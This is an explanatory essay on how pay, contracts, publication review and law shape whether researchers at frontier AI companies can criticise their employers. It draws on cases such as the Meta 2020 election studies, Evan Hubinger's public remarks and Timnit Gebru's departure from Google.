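# Independent Criticism by Researchers Employed at AI Companies: The Conditions That Make It Possible

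## Who these researchers are and why outsiders depend on them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Besides the engineers who build the models, these companies employ people who study the models' possible harms, such as deceiving users, treating some people unfairly or replacing workers. Sometimes one of these employees reaches a conclusion that the public would want to know and the company would prefer not to publish. Independent critique is criticism that the employer cannot change or suppress just because it dislikes the conclusion. Whether an employee can offer it depends on pay, contracts, law and access to data. Such criticism is important because so much knowledge about AI is now held inside companies.

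### What insiders can see

Model builders choose the training data and write and run the training code, so they know what went into a model. They also work with versions the public never gets to use. Safety researchers test those versions for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. Some specialise in alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intended, and look for signs that it lies or evades instructions. Safety researchers can often read full test results and the company's records of incidents in which a model did something harmful or forbidden, while outsiders usually get a summary the company wrote.

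Ethics and social-impact researchers study bias, privacy, environmental cost and effects on users. The best-known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google dismissed her in December 2020 (the company called it a resignation) after she and senior managers disagreed over a conference paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) reports that just under 7,000 people signed a letter in her support, 2,695 of them Google employees.

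Policy staff draft the company's positions on regulation and meet legislators, so they know what it asks for in private. Economists are the newest group. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that since May Google had hired Alexander Imas and Anthropic had hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, all prominent economics professors. Economists who take these jobs gain access to internal data on how customers use chatbots.

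That access is less useful for questions about jobs than it sounds. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that researchers can tell whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker by watching an employer redesign its workflow, but not from usage data. A labour economist with good contacts in ordinary firms may therefore know more about some of AI's effects on jobs than anyone at OpenAI.

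Outsiders have no comparable substitute for these researchers on questions about the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, and universities alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training dataset, the length of training or the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model). Outsiders can still send questions to many of these models over the internet, and where a developer publishes the parameters, they can examine the inner workings of the finished model. But Stanford HAI warns that the missing material limits their ability to reproduce results, audit development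 and check safety claims.

### How the work moved from universities to companies

Whoever has the most data and computing power has an advantage in deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Internet companies had collected the data through their products, and technical and privacy constraints made it hard to share with universities. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google and joined the company with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat that sale as an early sign of what followed.

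Public funding for AI research did not keep up with company spending. In 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Academic laboratories developed about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but less than 10% in the 2020s, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The same article cites Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined DeepMind to get the data, computing power and budget she needed for safety research on the most advanced models.

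Jurowetzki and colleagues made an early attempt to count the AI researchers who moved from academia to industry. They collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020, identified each author's employer from the listed affiliation, and kept the 60,701 researchers whose careers they could follow for at least five years. About 89% had stayed outside industry throughout, 3% had always worked in companies, and 8% had moved from academia to a company. Deep-learning specialists and highly cited authors were the most likely to move. A quarter of the job moves from the five top-ranked institutions were into industry.

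The method misses researchers who join a company and stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking publication records to the US Census Bureau's job records, which track people whether or not they publish. Among 42,000 AI researchers, they found 48% in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. But "industry" covers every job outside colleges and universities, and an "AI researcher" is anyone who has published mostly in AI or a neighbouring field. Only some of that 68% can be working at the companies that build the leading models.

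The census data also give the best measure of what outsiders lose. After a permanent move to industry, researchers wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Some of the drop in papers may reflect choice, since people tired of writing them have more reason to leave a university. Publication review and trade secrecy could also explain some of it, but the averages cannot separate these effects from choice. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study by Jurowetzki and others, adds that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move.

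According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, with 149 professors taking industry jobs and 62 founding start-ups. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 model of who leaves. According to the model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

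The share of new AI-related PhDs in the United States and Canada going to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, according to figures by Nur Ahmed and others cited in *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025). It has since fallen. In the survey that Stanford HAI uses, industry's share of new PhDs with jobs in industry, academia or government dropped from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. (Counting graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work, the 2024 figure is 63%.) The number going to industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain".

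That is fair for first jobs, but the survey does not cover professors who leave in mid-career. It also stops before the hiring of 2026, for which there are names and rough counts but no rate. 爱范儿 reports that The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician, won his field's most prestigious award and announced within minutes that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta the same month, and Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told reporters in September that she worried about losing faculty, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

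Many of these professors are formally on leave, so they could in principle go back and speak freely. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that most of them will. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, quotes him on how hard it would be to give up a company's computing resources for a university's. According to 爱范儿, about 70% of the older movers in the census data were still in companies five years later.

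Universities still wrote the large majority of AI papers in the decade that Färber and Tampakis (2023) studied in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, although papers with company authors drew more citations. Companies also fund some of the research that universities publish. But outsiders now see less of the research done inside companies. At five large AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

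### How a company employs them

Most of these researchers in the United States work at will, so either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. In Britain and continental Europe, the law generally requires employers, such as DeepMind in London, to have a fair reason for dismissing someone, at least after a qualifying period.

Pay comes as salary and equity. Equity means shares, or units that track the value of shares. Employees earn it in instalments by staying at the company for several years, often four, and the part they have earned is called vested. Someone who resigns or loses the job in the second year of a four-year grant gives up roughly half or more. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, though OpenAI's exit agreements put that in doubt until a public dispute in 2024. If the shares do not trade on an exchange, the holder also depends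 on the company for chances to sell them.

Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year in 2021, against $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. Fortune (2026) described cash packages in the high six and seven figures at the established companies. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. Few people earn that much, but even a much smaller unvested grant gives them a reason to stay quiet until the next instalment vests.

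When they join, employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which typically bars them from revealing code, unreleased models, internal test results and business plans, and which still applies after they leave. Research meant for the public also goes through publication review, in which the company can approve a draft, ask for changes, delay it or block it. Review can catch errors, protect customers' data and keep instructions for misuse out of print, but it can also stop a paper because its conclusion is awkward for the company. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers had forbidden them to publish. He would not name the firms, so outsiders cannot check why they refused.

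A professor on leave has more protection than most, because they can return to a university job. Before ChatGPT, many company laboratories also let established academics keep a part-time university post. Fortune (2025) reported that professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become less common.

Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents, do some of the checking. The company cannot fire their staff, but it usually decides which model they may test, for how long and with what background information, and it often asks them to sign confidentiality terms. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may still need the same company to give it access to the next model.

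### The difficulty

The people with the best information about frontier AI depend on the organisations they would criticise. An employee who speaks out risks a salary, unvested equity and the access that made the criticism possible. Anyone who leaves to speak out is still bound by confidentiality, and their knowledge goes out of date within months because they have not seen the next model.

AI companies also attract people who have never worked for one. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. He thinks that the prospect alone can narrow the research they choose and the policies they recommend. This is his impression of a single group, but the hiring figures make it plausible. Kevin Frazier writes in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that as professors and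 students leave universities, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

Tiku reported that Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, defends its research as giving everyone better information, including when the results reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, formerly a researcher at the Brookings Institution, credits Anthropic with sharing its usage data openly and expects the newly hired economists to push for more. Companies also have a selfish reason to allow some criticism, since a research group that only praised its employer would soon lose credibility.

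Selective publication is the harder problem, because a company can publish only true findings, including some unflattering ones, and still withhold the few that matter most. Outside readers see what passed review but cannot know what did not. An employee who was free to speak could tell them.

How free these researchers are to criticize depends on their rights to choose and publish research, the terms of their contracts and equity, legal protection, the means to prove retaliation, internal channels for concerns, the security to stay or leave, and control over funding and access. It also depends on how fast companies and lawmakers can change any of these conditions.

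## What independence means for an employee

Employees have freedom of thought if they can form a view on their employer's technology, choose research questions about it, and voice that view at work without penalty. They have freedom of manoeuvre if they have the practical means to act on that view: time, data, computing power, outside contacts, permission to publish, and the ability to refuse work or leave. Criticism is independent when the employer cannot change or suppress it because of its conclusion, and this requires some of both freedoms. An employer can prevent such criticism by punishing the critic or by withholding what the critic needs to make the case.

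An employee can be free to hold and voice a critical view but lack the means to investigate it. For example, an economist at a frontier developer might suspect that the company's chatbot is putting call-centre staff out of work. She says so at lunch and tells her manager, and she isn't punished for it. But she cannot query the customer records, the company won't give her three months for the study, and she may not show a draft to an outside labour economist. Her view remains a hunch, and the company can truthfully reply that it has seen no evidence.

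### Neighbouring ideas

Critics can be independent without being neutral, and they often have strong views and a good deal at stake in the outcome. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in a post that The Code/X Archive preserves that he works there in the hope of making extinction-level outcomes less likely. He also wrote that he had signed an open letter about slowing AI development. He is not neutral, but whether his criticism is independent depends on what Anthropic could do in response to it.

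Academic freedom is a broader right that allows university scholars to choose their subjects, publish what they find, and have their work judged by other scholars rather than administrators. Company researchers have no equivalent right by default, but independent critique does not require all of these freedoms. A company can reasonably tell its staff to work on its products. It is also unclear how far the legal versions of academic freedom apply to companies. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* notes that the European Charter for Researchers explicitly covers private-sector research, but finds it uncertain whether firms such as OpenAI and Google count as researchers under it.

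Loyal internal dissent stays inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, once described this kind of job on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that one core responsibility of his team, Alignment Stress-Testing, was to find places where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety. He invited criticism from anyone, promised to read all of it, and said he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. A team like that can do a lot of good, but the company decides what to do with its findings and whether to share them with anyone outside.

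Whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, usually by disclosing facts that their employer has kept private. The law protects some of these disclosures, but much valuable criticism would not qualify because it alleges no misconduct. For example, a researcher might say that her company's main safety technique will probably fail on stronger models.

### Has the employer interfered, and could it?

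One way to judge a researcher's independence is an interference test, which examines whether the employer blocked the paper, softened it, delayed it until it no longer mattered, or sidelined the researcher. Drafts, review records and personnel decisions can in principle settle this. Another is a power test, which examines what the employer could do if the researcher reached a conclusion it strongly disliked, who would stop it, and what consequences the employer would face. This requires reading contracts and laws and finding out who controls the money and the data.

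In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never interferes, Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. The comparison with a job is loose, since an employee can resign, but an employee who resigns loses the access that made the criticism worth hearing.

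A company has real power over publication but little arbitrary power if it may block a paper only on written grounds, such as customers' privacy, and the researcher can appeal the decision to somebody the company does not control. If managers may block any paper for any reason, the company has a great deal of arbitrary power, even if they approve everything. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design its model's character. He noted that he had shown the post to communications staff at his old and new employers and that he spoke only for himself. That practice is compatible with full independence or with none, depending on what the communications staff could have done about a sentence they disliked.

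Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend the older view of freedom, reply to Pettit that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a boss who could censor you but almost certainly won't has hardly reduced your freedom. That seems right for many purposes, but it works badly for criticism, because interference becomes more likely the more unwelcome the conclusion is. Suppose a company's researchers write 100 papers and the company blocks the two that are seriously damaging. Its 98% approval rate comes entirely from papers that didn't test whether it would allow serious criticism.

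The power test also has a weakness, because nobody passes it completely. Universities close departments and foundations drop grants. The test works better as a question of degree, based on how many people would have to agree to suppress the criticism, whether outsiders would notice, and how much the institution would lose by trying. The standard of independent critique is a power test because it uses the word "cannot". The interference test is still useful, since a company's past conduct is some evidence of what it will do.

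### The Meta election studies

In the spring of 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics agreed to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. They asked some users to deactivate their accounts, gave others a feed in reverse chronological order, and surveyed them over several months. The first four of about 17 planned papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project in order to report on whether Meta had shaped the research to suit its interests. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and did 41 interviews. He explained his verdict at length in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

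Meta did well on the interference test. The outside academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over research design, within limits, and over how to interpret and present the results. They often disagreed with Meta's researchers about methods, and when they did, the academics decided. Meta's communications department wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, a senior executive, before the papers appeared, but Meta waited after the lead academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, objected. Wagner thought the statement claimed more than the papers showed, but he judged the studies themselves rigorous and trustworthy.

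Wagner also wrote that nobody should copy Meta's arrangement with the academics, because they had "independence by permission". Times Higher Education quoted him more harshly, as saying that this "is not independent at all". That is fair as a comment on who held the power, though it would be too strong as a comment on the findings, which Wagner himself trusts. Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. It could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds, and it refused to let the academics invent new changes to the platform that might reduce polarisation. The academics could check code and watch a Meta researcher run an analysis over a shared screen, but they could not load individual users' data on their own computers.

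It is hard to tell permission from interference, even with an observer in the room. One team wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta would not supply it at the level of individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it was a pity about the network data, and a Meta researcher answered that they could have done it. When the academic pointed out that Meta had said no, the Meta researcher explained that another paper in the project was using different kinds of network data. Wagner, the observer, could not establish whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

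The other episode concerns the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and they told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal. The first wave of headlines therefore suited Meta, though every step was defensible and no one had to censor anything.

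The academics could have had the raw data if they had become temporary Meta employees, but they declined because they wanted no financial tie. Meta's own researchers had the data but lacked that independence. Wagner concluded that regulation should protect researchers inside platform companies so that they can share more data and speak more openly about how their companies work.

### Evan Hubinger's agreement with a critic

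Hubinger is a better example because he is an employee. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Marks posted a similar thread in a personal capacity.

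Hubinger kept his job. According to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT, he soon wrote a second post saying that Anthropic's own risk report acknowledges the concern and rates the danger from present models as low. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that second post. Readers had misunderstood him, and he may have written it to correct them, or somebody may have asked him to write it. Outsiders can't know, but nothing on the public record amounts to interference.

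The result of the power test is less comfortable. Hubinger presumably works at will, like most of his American colleagues, so Anthropic could have dismissed him within the limits of the law. He was protected mostly because dismissing him would have been absurd and would have damaged the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists within the company. In July, Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the same letter as Marks, Fortune reported. Hubinger therefore said roughly what his employer says about the size of the risk. The remark about having no plan was more awkward for Anthropic,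 so it is stronger evidence that the company tolerates candour. A harder test would be a current researcher publishing something that Anthropic denies or has decided to withhold.

Many people did not take the post as criticism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post, which came weeks before an expected share sale, was widely cast as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. To suspect marketing, people needed to know only that Anthropic could have stopped him and didn't. Independence by permission puts the critic at a disadvantage, because as long as the employer holds a veto, outsiders can read even sincere criticism as something the employer wanted said.

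### Three hypothetical researchers

Real cases mix several things together, so it helps to invent some simpler ones.

A researcher whose company has never censored her passes the interference test, but she may not be independent if she writes only what the company welcomes. Suppose she could study 20 questions, and honest work on ten of them would turn up harm. If she senses which ten and works on the others, every paper she publishes can be correct, but a reader who treats them as a fair sample will conclude that the company's products are harmless. She may not notice that she is doing this. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, conceded that people do not become free by ceasing to want what is forbidden, and Pettit has used that concession to argue that they do not become free by keeping the powerful happy either. Judging whether she is independent requires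 knowing what would happen if she picked one of the questions she avoids, and a clean record of approvals does not show that.

A researcher's contract may say that nobody can edit her work or fire her for her opinions, while the company refuses to give her its usage logs. If it refuses because the logs contain private conversations, and would also refuse a colleague with a flattering hypothesis, it has limited her research but not her independence. If it refuses because of what she is likely to find, it has changed the content of her criticism before she writes it. The two refusals look the same from outside, so the company can advertise her freedom of speech at very little risk.

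A researcher who criticises a frontier developer while working for its main rival is independent of that developer, which cannot fire her or cut her pay. She is not independent of her own employer, and she will probably write less about the faults the two companies share. Independence therefore has to be judged separately for each company and subject. Her criticism may well be true, since a rival has the skill and the motive to find real faults. Readers need to know who pays her and should check her evidence, and they should not take her silence about her employer as a sign that it is free of those faults.

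### The case for protecting insiders' criticism

The argument for protecting employees' criticism rests on four claims: insiders know things about frontier AI that outsiders do not, the public has a stake in those things, silence about them does harm, and nobody else can supply the same criticism. If all four are true, society has good reason to stop employers from suppressing that criticism. There is a serious objection to each step of the argument.

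Insiders know more than outsiders, but they also have biases. Companies that talk about extinction attract people who already worry about it. Employees may exaggerate the importance of their work, and people who leave may hold grudges. How much this matters depends on the claim. Hubinger's 10% estimate rests on judgement about an unprecedented technology, and his access to unreleased models helps him only a little with that. The estimate is also not far from the view outside the company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's position matters more for his statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because he would be among the first to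 know if one existed. Insiders deserve the most weight on what their company has done, measured or failed to do, and less on forecasts. Their biases are a poor reason to let the employer decide which of them get heard, because the employer is predictably biased in its own favour.

The public's stake does not extend to everything an insider knows. People have an interest in whether a model is dangerous, but very little in the details of its training code, which competitors could use. Publishing some technical details, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, would harm the public. These limits narrow the public's claim, but a great deal of criticism needs neither kind of detail (Hubinger's post contained none). A company may still call a paper dangerous or proprietary when it is only embarrassing. A fair check is to ask whether the company would withhold the same detail from a paper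 that made it look good. If a claim is worthless without the dangerous evidence, a researcher could show that evidence in confidence to a government body or a third-party evaluator, but this only helps if the company does not choose who judges.

The objection from loyalty is that public criticism also does harm. A company shares its secrets with staff on trust, and if any meeting might turn into a public post, managers will hold smaller meetings and leave out safety researchers first. Some employees accept this reasoning for themselves and save their influence for decisions they hope to change from inside. In the 1980s the philosopher Ronald Duska answered the general objection by arguing that a company is not a proper object of loyalty, since it exists to make money and will drop an employee when that is profitable. Even if employees do owe a company loyalty, that is a good reason to raise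 problems internally first and keep real secrets, but a weak reason to stay silent about risks to people outside the company, who never agreed to bear them. The prediction about smaller meetings is harder to dismiss. If it is correct, protection for public critics would have to include some protection against being excluded from internal discussions.

Outside critics are often enough for released products, since anyone with an account can test a chatbot for bias or bad advice. They are much less effective at scrutinizing what happens before release and decisions nobody announces. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, a study of technology firms' ethics boards and review procedures, could not determine whether these had ever changed or halted a project, because companies do not report detailed evaluations. Outsiders are also not necessarily independent. *A critique of current approaches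 to privacy in machine learning* cites several studies finding that large technology companies finance a large share of AI academics. It adds that the companies thereby ensure that research serves their interests, but funding figures alone cannot show this. The strongest argument against relying on outsiders alone comes from the Meta project, where capable outsiders with unusual access heard only after *Science* had accepted their paper that they might have been able to use network data. Whether Meta's researchers held back or the two sides misunderstood each other, the outsiders depended on insiders to tell them what data existed. Outside critics would be far more effective with help from insiders, who know which questions to ask.

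The argument supports employees' right not to be suppressed more strongly than their freedom to pursue whatever research they choose. There is little reason to require a company to fund every study its critics would like to run, but the case is stronger that it should not withhold data it has already collected from staff cleared to see it because of what they might conclude. Most of the difficult disputes fall between these two cases.

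### What UNESCO and the AI ethics community have asked for

Governments have agreed to something close to this, at least formally. In November 2017 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018). It applies to all scientific researchers, including those at companies, whatever the legal status of their employer.

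Under its terms, researchers should have the intellectual freedom to "pursue, expound and defend the scientific truth as they see it", and protection from undue influence on their judgement. They should be free to comment on a project's ethical, social or ecological value. If a technology undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or is "dual use" (has both peaceful and harmful applications), they may withdraw from the work on grounds of conscience, and they have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. Employers should protect them from retribution. An employer that thinks it must depart from any of these terms should specify the cases as explicitly and narrowly as possible.

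The provisions on publishing come close to applying the power test. Employers may restrict publication, and the text recognises their rights along with the public interest. But states should ensure that employers keep restrictions to a strict minimum and write them clearly into the terms of employment. Researchers should know how to find out whether a restriction applies to a particular case and how to appeal. A company that followed these rules could still block a paper, but it could not easily do so on a whim.

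The text is weak on enforcement. It does not have the status of law, according to IYBSSD2022, the site of a United Nations-backed year of basic science, and it asks states only to "urge" employers other than governments to comply. UNESCO wrote to member states in 2018 asking them to pass the text on, because it also concerns the private sector. A researcher at a frontier developer can quote it to her manager but cannot enforce it in court. Today it is mainly useful as a published standard against which anyone can compare a company's publication rules.

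*Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2021) argues that the freedom of AI ethics researchers should be protected in companies as well as universities, and notes that both settings involve duties, dissent and conflicts of interest. Its 17 authors wrote it after Google had parted with Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. The paper proposes that the field develop its own professional standards and act collectively to support its members, especially those from marginalised groups, who may find it harder to speak out and be heard.

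Collective support can make retaliation more damaging to the employer, which is one of the things the power test measures, but it cannot remove the employer's power to retaliate. Gebru did not get her job back, despite the many signatures on the letter supporting her.

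## Choosing questions and publishing answers

UNESCO's rules allow employers to restrict publication within limits, and AI companies do so mostly through publication review. They also influence research earlier and less visibly, because managers decide which questions researchers get the time and data to study.

### How publication review works

Review procedures vary and companies rarely publish them, but a typical review goes roughly like this. The author enters a finished draft in an internal system, ideally a few weeks before a conference deadline. A manager or senior scientist judges whether the work is sound enough to carry the company's name. Lawyers look for trade secrets, personal data, inventions the company may want to patent, and sentences that someone suing the company could quote. Security staff may check whether the paper would help attackers. If the topic is sensitive, policy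 and communications staff read the draft as well. A senior person then approves the draft, returns it for changes or rejects it.

Some grounds for refusing to publish a paper are easier to check than others. An outsider who saw a draft could tell whether it contained customers' messages. Scientific quality is also a proper ground for refusal, but it is a matter of judgement, and a manager who dislikes a paper's conclusion can nearly always find a flaw, such as a missing citation, to justify refusing it.

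A company can defend delaying a paper more easily than refusing to publish it, because it can truthfully say that it blocked nothing. A refusal leaves evidence in the form of a draft, a decision and usually an author who objects. A six-month delay matters little for a mathematical result, but it can amount to a refusal for a test of a chatbot now on sale, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

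When reviewers tone a paper down, the public still gets the evidence, and a careful reader can draw the harsher conclusion unless the reviewers also remove a result or the name of the product. If a manager never assigns the question, there is no draft to review. This kind of control is the hardest to identify and the easiest to exercise innocently, because the manager may simply have needed the researcher for something else.

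Companies have sought similar powers over outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

### Why companies direct research

Managers usually direct research for reasons unrelated to hiding bad news. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a simple economic account. In this account, scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so. A university commits to letting them choose. A company cannot make that commitment, because its managers can always overrule a scientist later, so it has to pay more.

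In the model, several stages of research must succeed in a row to yield a product. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical line of work, which advances the product with probability *p*, or an alternative line, which never does. She would choose the practical line herself with probability α, but neither she nor her employer knows which line she will prefer when she takes the job. *R* is the pay she could get in another profession, and *z* is the extra pay that would compensate her for doing the work she likes less. An employer must therefore pay *R* if she chooses her own work and *R* + (1 − α)*z* if the employer directs it, since she then expects an unwelcome order with probability 1 − α.

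Let Π be the value of success at the current stage. A free scientist is worth α*p*Π − *R* to whoever funds her, and a directed one *p*Π − *R* − (1 − α)*z*. Directing her pays when

(1 − α)*p*Π > (1 − α)*z*, or more simply *p*Π > *z*.

The left side of the first inequality is the extra output from giving orders, and the right side is the pay saved by granting freedom. If that saving is *s*, the condition is (1 − α)*p*Π > *s*. The α cancels in the short version because a scientist who would probably choose the practical line anyway adds little output by taking orders and asks for little extra pay to take them.

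Aghion and colleagues illustrate their argument with salaries of $200,000 for a directed scientist and $100,000 for a free one. Suppose also that α is 0.6 and *p* is 0.1, which makes *z* $250,000. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (Π) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Free scientist | $20,000 | $5.9 million |
| Directed scientist | $0 | $9.8 million |

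Giving researchers orders costs $100,000 in pay at either stage, but it adds only $80,000 of expected output at the early stage, compared with $4 million at the late stage. Π, the value of success at a stage, is small early on because the later stages can still fail. In the paper's own example, a drug worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages. If the last nine have a combined one-in-a-thousand chance of success, success at the first is worth only about $10 million. Aghion and colleagues conclude that early research belongs in universities and late research in companies.

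They also consider companies that leave scientists some freedom. Their examples in 2008 were 3M and Google, which apparently gave certain employees one day a week for their own research. In this version, a manager has to work to learn enough about a project to overrule the scientist, and this becomes more worthwhile as the payoff approaches. Freedom should therefore shrink as research gets closer to a product.

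The model leaves out research that benefits the public but costs the company money. It assumes that a scientist who chooses her own projects can lose the company no more than her salary. Suppose she has a 2% chance of publishing a finding that costs the company $20 million in sales and spares the public $100 million of harm. The company's expected loss is $400,000, four times what it saves on her pay, so it will assign her other work even though the expected public benefit is $2 million. Such findings usually concern products already on sale, when the company's ordinary commercial reasons for telling scientists what to work on are also strongest.

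The model also omits publication review, the separate decision about whether a company scientist may publish. That decision matters because a company often wants to know about a fault in its product, if only to fix it or prepare for a lawsuit, but does not want anyone else to know. Such a company would probably commission the study and keep the results private.

### What scientists give up for the right to publish

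In 2004, before the model existed, the economist Scott Stern tested its main assumption. He compared several job offers made to the same person. Comparing the pay of different scientists does not work, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Williams 2015), the data covered 164 offers to 66 biologists finishing their first postdoctoral job. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue existing research.

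Stern found that when the same person had several job offers, those with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. They add that this average misses scientists who would not join a company at any salary, because those scientists never receive company offers to compare.

Scientists differ in how much they care about publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the pay they wanted in return for not publishing varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for nothing. Those who valued papers as a way to advance knowledge asked for more than those who valued them for their careers, and more able and better-trained scientists also asked for more. A company that restricts publication without raising pay will therefore tend to lose some of the people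 best equipped to criticise it and keep those who mind the restriction least.

Neither study covers AI, and Stern's sample is small. His figures are also for base salary, while much of the pay at a frontier developer is equity. The best-paid AI researchers in industry earn about five times what their university counterparts earn, so a 20–30% discount for freedom to publish would be easy to overlook. More importantly, both studies estimate the monetary value of permission to publish in general, which may not include permission to publish results that hurt the employer.

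### Google's ethics researchers

Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 concerned a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, Mitchell and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine. After the authors submitted the paper to a conference, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

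Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. She says Google fired her.

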